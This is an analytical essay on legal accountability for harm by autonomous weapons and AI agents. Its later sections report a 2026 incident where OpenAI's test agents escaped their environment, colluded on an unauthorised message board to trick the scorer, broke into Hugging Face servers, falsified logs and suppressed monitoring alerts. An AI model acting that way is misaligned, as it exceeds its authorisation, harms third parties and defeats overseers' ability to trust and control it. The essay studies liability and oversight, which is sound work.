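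Scharf and Bazzy offer a second route, convicting people as accessories to a "digital co-perpetrator". They draw on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted in 2014 for helping others to attack the village of Bogoro, partly by supplying weapons. This approach fits developers better because an accessory does not need effective control. But Katanga knew that the people he helped intended to commit crimes, and the rule under which the court convicted him requires a group with a common purpose. It would cover a developer who knowingly helps soldiers to kill civilians, but not one who supplies faulty software to soldiers acting in good faith.

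### Is the gap overstated?

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, thinks it would be unjust to convict commanders for the actions of a weapon that they "can neither predict nor punish" (quoted in Spadaro). Her objection resembles Murphy's complaint that the army condemned Yamashita for a disorder he could not control. It is a convincing defence for the colonel whose drone failed without warning, but a much weaker one for the colonel who ignored two reports and could therefore have predicted another attack.

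Commanders may also be morally responsible for harm where the law cannot hold them liable. Ann-Katrien Oimann and Adriana Salatino (2024, *AI and Ethics*) consider whether a human who supervises an AI system is morally responsible for the harm it does. They find the idea sound in theory, but they draw on psychological research to question whether people can supervise such systems well enough in practice. They do not think this doubt rules the idea out. Moral responsibility of this kind needs no guilty subordinate, so it avoids Spadaro's main objection. The practical worry remains, because it is unfair to blame a supervisor for missing an error that hardly anyone in the same position would have caught.

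Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, argued in 2023 that critics exaggerate the accountability gap. Ordinary weapons already kill civilians without anyone being guilty of a crime. A cruise missile may malfunction, or a soldier may fire at a vehicle he sincerely believes is an enemy tank. In Heller's view, gaps created by autonomous weapons are a concern only if they are "larger than the ones that currently exist" when states use human soldiers. He expects them to be smaller because he thinks the machines will identify targets more accurately.

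Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that human and machine error rates are hard to compare. Armies do not publish reliable figures on how often humans hit the wrong target, so there is no baseline for judging the machines. Human and machine errors are also hard to separate, because people choose the training data and define what counts as a target, and the software's output then shapes what officers decide. Bo also denies that the existing accountability gap is inevitable. Drawing on work by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, Bo describes how a targeting team can kill civilians while every member believes that someone else made the mistake, and adding AI gives them one more thing to blame.

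Heller is right about unforeseen faults, which resemble a missile malfunction. His comparison is less reassuring about known defects. Other soldiers may not repeat one soldier's mistake about a tank, but a software fault can recur in every drone that runs the same version, and each recurrence gives commanders more warning. Bo expects criminal courts to focus more on whether the people in charge failed to supervise the system and whether they could have foreseen the risk.

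Courts have had no chance to do so yet. Bo knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. Battlefield evidence is also hard to interpret. Scharf and Bazzy cite reports that Lancet-3 drones, which Russia uses in Ukraine, have attacked targets after losing communication. If one killed civilians, investigators would have to find out whether its operators expected it to keep attacking without communication, and how often it had done so before.

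Bo also worries that courts will blame the wrong person. As airliners became more automated, investigators and the public kept holding pilots responsible for accidents, even when the pilots had little control over the aircraft. A sergeant who launches a drone could easily end up in the same position.

### What states owe

A state can be responsible for a death even when no individual is guilty of a crime. Under Protocol I, it is responsible for every breach of the law of war by members of its armed forces, and it may have to pay compensation. A claimant does not usually need to prove that anyone had a guilty mind. Spadaro gives the example of the duty to take precautions, which requires people who plan an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including in their choice of weapons. Breaking that duty is not in itself an international crime, but it can make the state responsible.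 The colonel who kept using drones she knew were faulty probably broke this duty, whatever the sergeant knew.

This does not help much when the fault was new. If the unit took every feasible precaution, it may have broken no rule, and then the state owes the passengers' families nothing. Crootof proposes "war torts", modelled on the part of civil law that makes people pay for injuries they cause. In her 2022 version, states would pay for civilian harm in war whether or not the act was lawful. She means this to supplement criminal law, which would still have to deal with commanders at fault.

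War torts suit unforeseen failures much better than command responsibility, because they compensate victims without labeling anyone a war criminal. The main difficulty is enforcement, as it already is for state responsibility. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and national courts usually grant foreign states immunity for what their forces do in war.

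States had a chance to settle some of this in November 2026, at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. An expert group had adopted a report on autonomous weapons on 4 September (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Human Rights Watch criticised the report for leaving out some of the progress states had made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

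The Geneva conference did not agree to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate one by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and early on 21 November the delegates settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving its legal status open. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

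The decision therefore created no new rule on who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills civilians. On this question, the treaty's expert group had agreed only on non-binding principles in 2019, which call for keeping these weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. Løvold notes that the new instrument also requires consensus, so either Russia or the United States can veto any later move under the convention to make the rules binding.

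## Could the doctrine make companies and executives answer for AI agents?

Command responsibility applies only to international crimes, such as war crimes and genocide. The doctrine does not apply when a company's AI agent breaks into another company's computers in peacetime, however careless the first company was. In such cases, it can serve only as a model for new rules. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, is a good test case. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the AI agents that broke in.

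### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by having agents attack software inside a test environment that should have kept them off the internet. It disabled some of the safeguards it uses in its products so that the results would show the models' full abilities. KQED noted that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

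Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

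The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether its safeguards were adequate. Much of the public evidence about the warnings therefore comes from OpenAI. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a hacking test whose agents were using the board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents had crashed a shared system, staff found signs that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they had found. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

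The tests resumed on 7 July. Within days the agents regained internet access through a previously unknown flaw, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected it with the tests only on 20 July, after a separate alert. It then stopped the tests, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the main model involved.

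On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil suit against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC but named no executive. The state alleges that OpenAI breached California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to change the company's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

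The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The total alone does not prove that OpenAI had notice, since any incidents after July came too late to serve as a warning.

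An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The case is at an early stage and will not end in a criminal conviction.

### Applying the civilian test

If a legislature copied the ICC's rule for civilian superiors and extended it to AI agents, the defendant would be a person, such as the executive in charge of OpenAI's testing, because the ICC tries only people. This analogy does not imply that anyone at OpenAI broke the law.

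The prosecution would have little trouble proving control. The executive could stop the tests, withdraw the agents' credentials and have the model retrained, which is more power than a general has over soldiers. Her lawyers might argue that the agents were out of control from 8 July. But OpenAI could still stop them because they were running on its computers, and it shut the tests down soon after it realised what was happening.

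Control over software differs from authority over people, however. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of managing people who act for others, might fail with agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Speed was a problem at OpenAI, where the agents found a general method of cheating within four hours. Once one of them had found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours. Some also learned to falsify the record of their actions. Greenblatt found this in more than 7% of the transcripts, although the examples were easy to spot.

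Investigators had less trouble interpreting the agents' behavior, because the agents had written out their reasons for joining the attack. Few military courts have such evidence about soldiers. But the threat of prison cannot deter an agent any more than it can deter a drone, so a superior's duty to prevent harm would matter much more than her duty to punish.

Knowledge would be the hardest element to prove, because the civilian test requires at least conscious disregard of clear information. At OpenAI, one team saw the message board in May, the staff on call dealt with the alert in June, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the board meant. Unless someone had put these facts together for the executive, she would probably be acquitted. The warnings were also about agents escaping from a test, while the charge would concern an attack on another company. Krnojelac's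 case suggests that this difference could matter, because knowing of beatings was not enough to give him notice of torture.

She would face a greater risk of conviction under the ICTY's rule. If the June alert had reached her office, a court could find that it was alarming enough to justify further inquiry, even if she never read it. Under the ICC's test for military commanders, a court might convict her even without any warning. A legislature that copied the civilian test would therefore protect executives whose companies are poor at passing warnings up to them.

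The majority in Bemba's appeal would ask exactly which precautions she should have taken, and there are good answers. Staff could have stopped the test on 27 June, or waited to restart it until someone had explained the message board. OpenAI could also have monitored the tests as it monitors its products. When it later ran its automatic review system on records of the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had a reason to disable safeguards that block hacking, since they would have spoiled the measurement, but that reason does not apply to a monitor that only alerts staff.

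Even a strong case on all these points would fail for lack of an underlying crime. No human at OpenAI is known to have ordered or intended the break-in, and an agent cannot commit a crime. One agent noted in its written reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against its goal of finding a solution. That would be strong evidence of a guilty mind in a human hacker, but the law does not treat the agent as a person. Calling it a "digital subordinate" would not change that, so the executive would be acquitted under the rule in Orić's case.

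### Does Murphy's objection carry over?

Murphy objected that Yamashita had lost control because of enemy attack, but OpenAI had no such enemy. It built the agents, set them tasks that may have been impossible, disabled safeguards, and restarted the tests two days after finding an intruder in a shared system. Its training may also have encouraged the behaviour. During one training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for weaknesses, and some earned rewards for exploiting them. The California Attorney General similarly argues that talk of "rogue" AI distracts from OpenAI's own decisions.

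Quincy Wright argued that commanders must discipline their forces beforehand. That argument fits an AI developer better than it fit Yamashita, who took over much of his army mid-campaign.

Murphy's other point, that no rule defined the commander's duties in such conditions, applies better to AI. OpenAI describes the break-in as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. An executive could fairly say that in early July 2026 nobody had settled what precautions such a test required, but she could not use that defence after a second break-in.

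### Rules that could do the same work

Under the American federal doctrine of respondeat superior, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and for the company's benefit. English law is narrower and requires a senior manager who acted within his authority. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) explains that both systems require a human with a guilty mind.

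Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, would remove that obstacle by treating the AI system as an employee. If a company controls the system and benefits from what it does, the system's conduct would count as the company's own, and courts would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Slabe replies that such patterns may be hard to prove, and that the company's guilt would not depend on how good its safeguards were. The benefit requirement is also hard to apply here, because the agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat in OpenAI's own test, which made the results less useful to OpenAI.

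American law already has a similar doctrine for company executives, called the responsible corporate officer doctrine. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a drug company that had shipped adulterated and misbranded drugs. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain that had stored food in a rodent-infested warehouse. The prosecution did not have to show that either man took part in the offence or knew of it, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct it. If an officer offers evidence that he was powerless to do so, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power.

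Murphy dissented in Dotterweich because he thought guilt was personal and a court should not lightly impute it to someone with no awareness of wrongdoing. Rutledge was among those who joined him. Both men later dissented in Yamashita as well, and Stone was in the majority in both cases.

The doctrine has two limits as a model. It developed around food and drug offences with modest penalties (Park's fine was $250), and an officer's liability still depends on an offence the law already defines. Slabe argues that no existing offence squarely fits what OpenAI's agents did, which would leave no offence for an officer to be liable for.

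Slabe's solution is a failure-to-prevent offence, a crime committed by an organisation that did not stop a specified wrong. It is based on a British statute of 2023, which makes a large organisation guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Under Slabe's version, the prosecution would have to prove that the defendant developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a threshold set in the statute. Internal use would count as deployment, so the offence would cover tests like OpenAI's. The company would escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

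The British offence, like command responsibility, depends on someone else's crime, whereas Slabe's depends only on harm. That solves the problem of the underlying crime, but an AI agent can cause great harm lawfully, for instance by helping one company drive another out of business. The statute would have to define the harm carefully, or it would punish companies for failing to prevent things people are free to do.

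Gabriel Weil, whose work Slabe discusses, would rely on civil claims instead. He compares developing advanced AI to keeping wild animals and would make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, even if they were careful. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that courts would impose such strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He expects that claimants would have to prove negligence, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Civil claims also need a willing claimant. Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which was probably sensible for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry.

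California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, makes a smaller change. In civil cases, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation or foreseeability, or blame someone else. Companies therefore cannot use a responsibility gap as an excuse, but a claimant still needs another rule that makes the company liable.

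| Rule | Who is liable? | What fault is needed? | Who must prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC civilian test, by analogy | The executive | Knowledge, or conscious disregard of clear information | Prosecution |
| Employer liability | The company | An employee's guilty mind | Prosecution |
| Diamantis's extension | The company | A guilty mind, inferred from patterns of harm | Prosecution |
| Dotterweich and Park | An officer with power over the violation | Failure to use that power | Prosecution, though the officer must raise powerlessness |
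| Slabe's offence | The company that developed and deployed the system | Lack of reasonable precautions | The company must prove that it took them |
| Weil's strict liability | The developer | None | Claimant proves only harm and causation |
| AB 316 | Whoever is liable under another civil rule | Whatever that rule requires | Usually the claimant |

### Objections to executive and corporate liability

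Criminal liability for individuals could easily fall on the wrong person. The most visible mistake at OpenAI was the on-call staff's advice on 27 June not to stop the test. Those staff could become scapegoats, like the pilots in Bo's history of automated aircraft. Command responsibility and the officer cases shift attention to superiors, but courts applying them might convict an executive over a warning that never left the team that received it.

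A corporate offence avoids that choice, but shareholders pay the fine. Slabe answers that a conviction also damages officers' careers, and that a court can put the company on probation and order it to run a supervised compliance programme. For OpenAI, that remedy seems better than prison because much of the failure lay in how teams shared what they knew.

Some executives face personal claims in civil courts. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued over harm to ChatGPT users, seeking to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

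Rules that make liability depend on warnings also give companies a reason not to look for them, as the ICTY's rule did for commanders. Companies that disclose problems can also have their disclosures used against them. Bonta's case relies partly on OpenAI's own report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts, as Boone notes. Slabe's reversed burden of proof gives companies a reason to monitor their agents, because a company that had not done so would struggle to show that it took reasonable precautions. It does less to encourage disclosure, since a company can monitor its agents closely without reporting what it finds. That calls for a separate duty to report incidents, which Slabe accepts regulators could enforce without proving fault.

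In OpenAI's case, the same company built the agents, ran them and chose their tasks. Responsibility is often more divided. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The model's developer, the company that turned it into an agent, the cloud provider and the user might each have been able to prevent this.

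The test of effective control suits cases where more than one person could have prevented the same act, because each would answer only for what was within their power. Slabe's offence fits these cases less well, since it covers a company that both developed and deployed the system and might not cover one that built a careless product on someone else's model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but companies that host or deploy the models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

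Harsh rules could also deter useful work, including the tests that developers use to learn how dangerous their models are. Slabe includes a defence mainly for this reason, so that careful labs are not convicted along with negligent ones. But nobody has yet settled what counts as careful. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), so a company could argue that its precautions were no worse than its competitors'. Courts in negligence cases treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof, because a whole industry can be careless. A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by requiring specific precautions, such as live monitoring of any test in which a company has disabled a model's safeguards.
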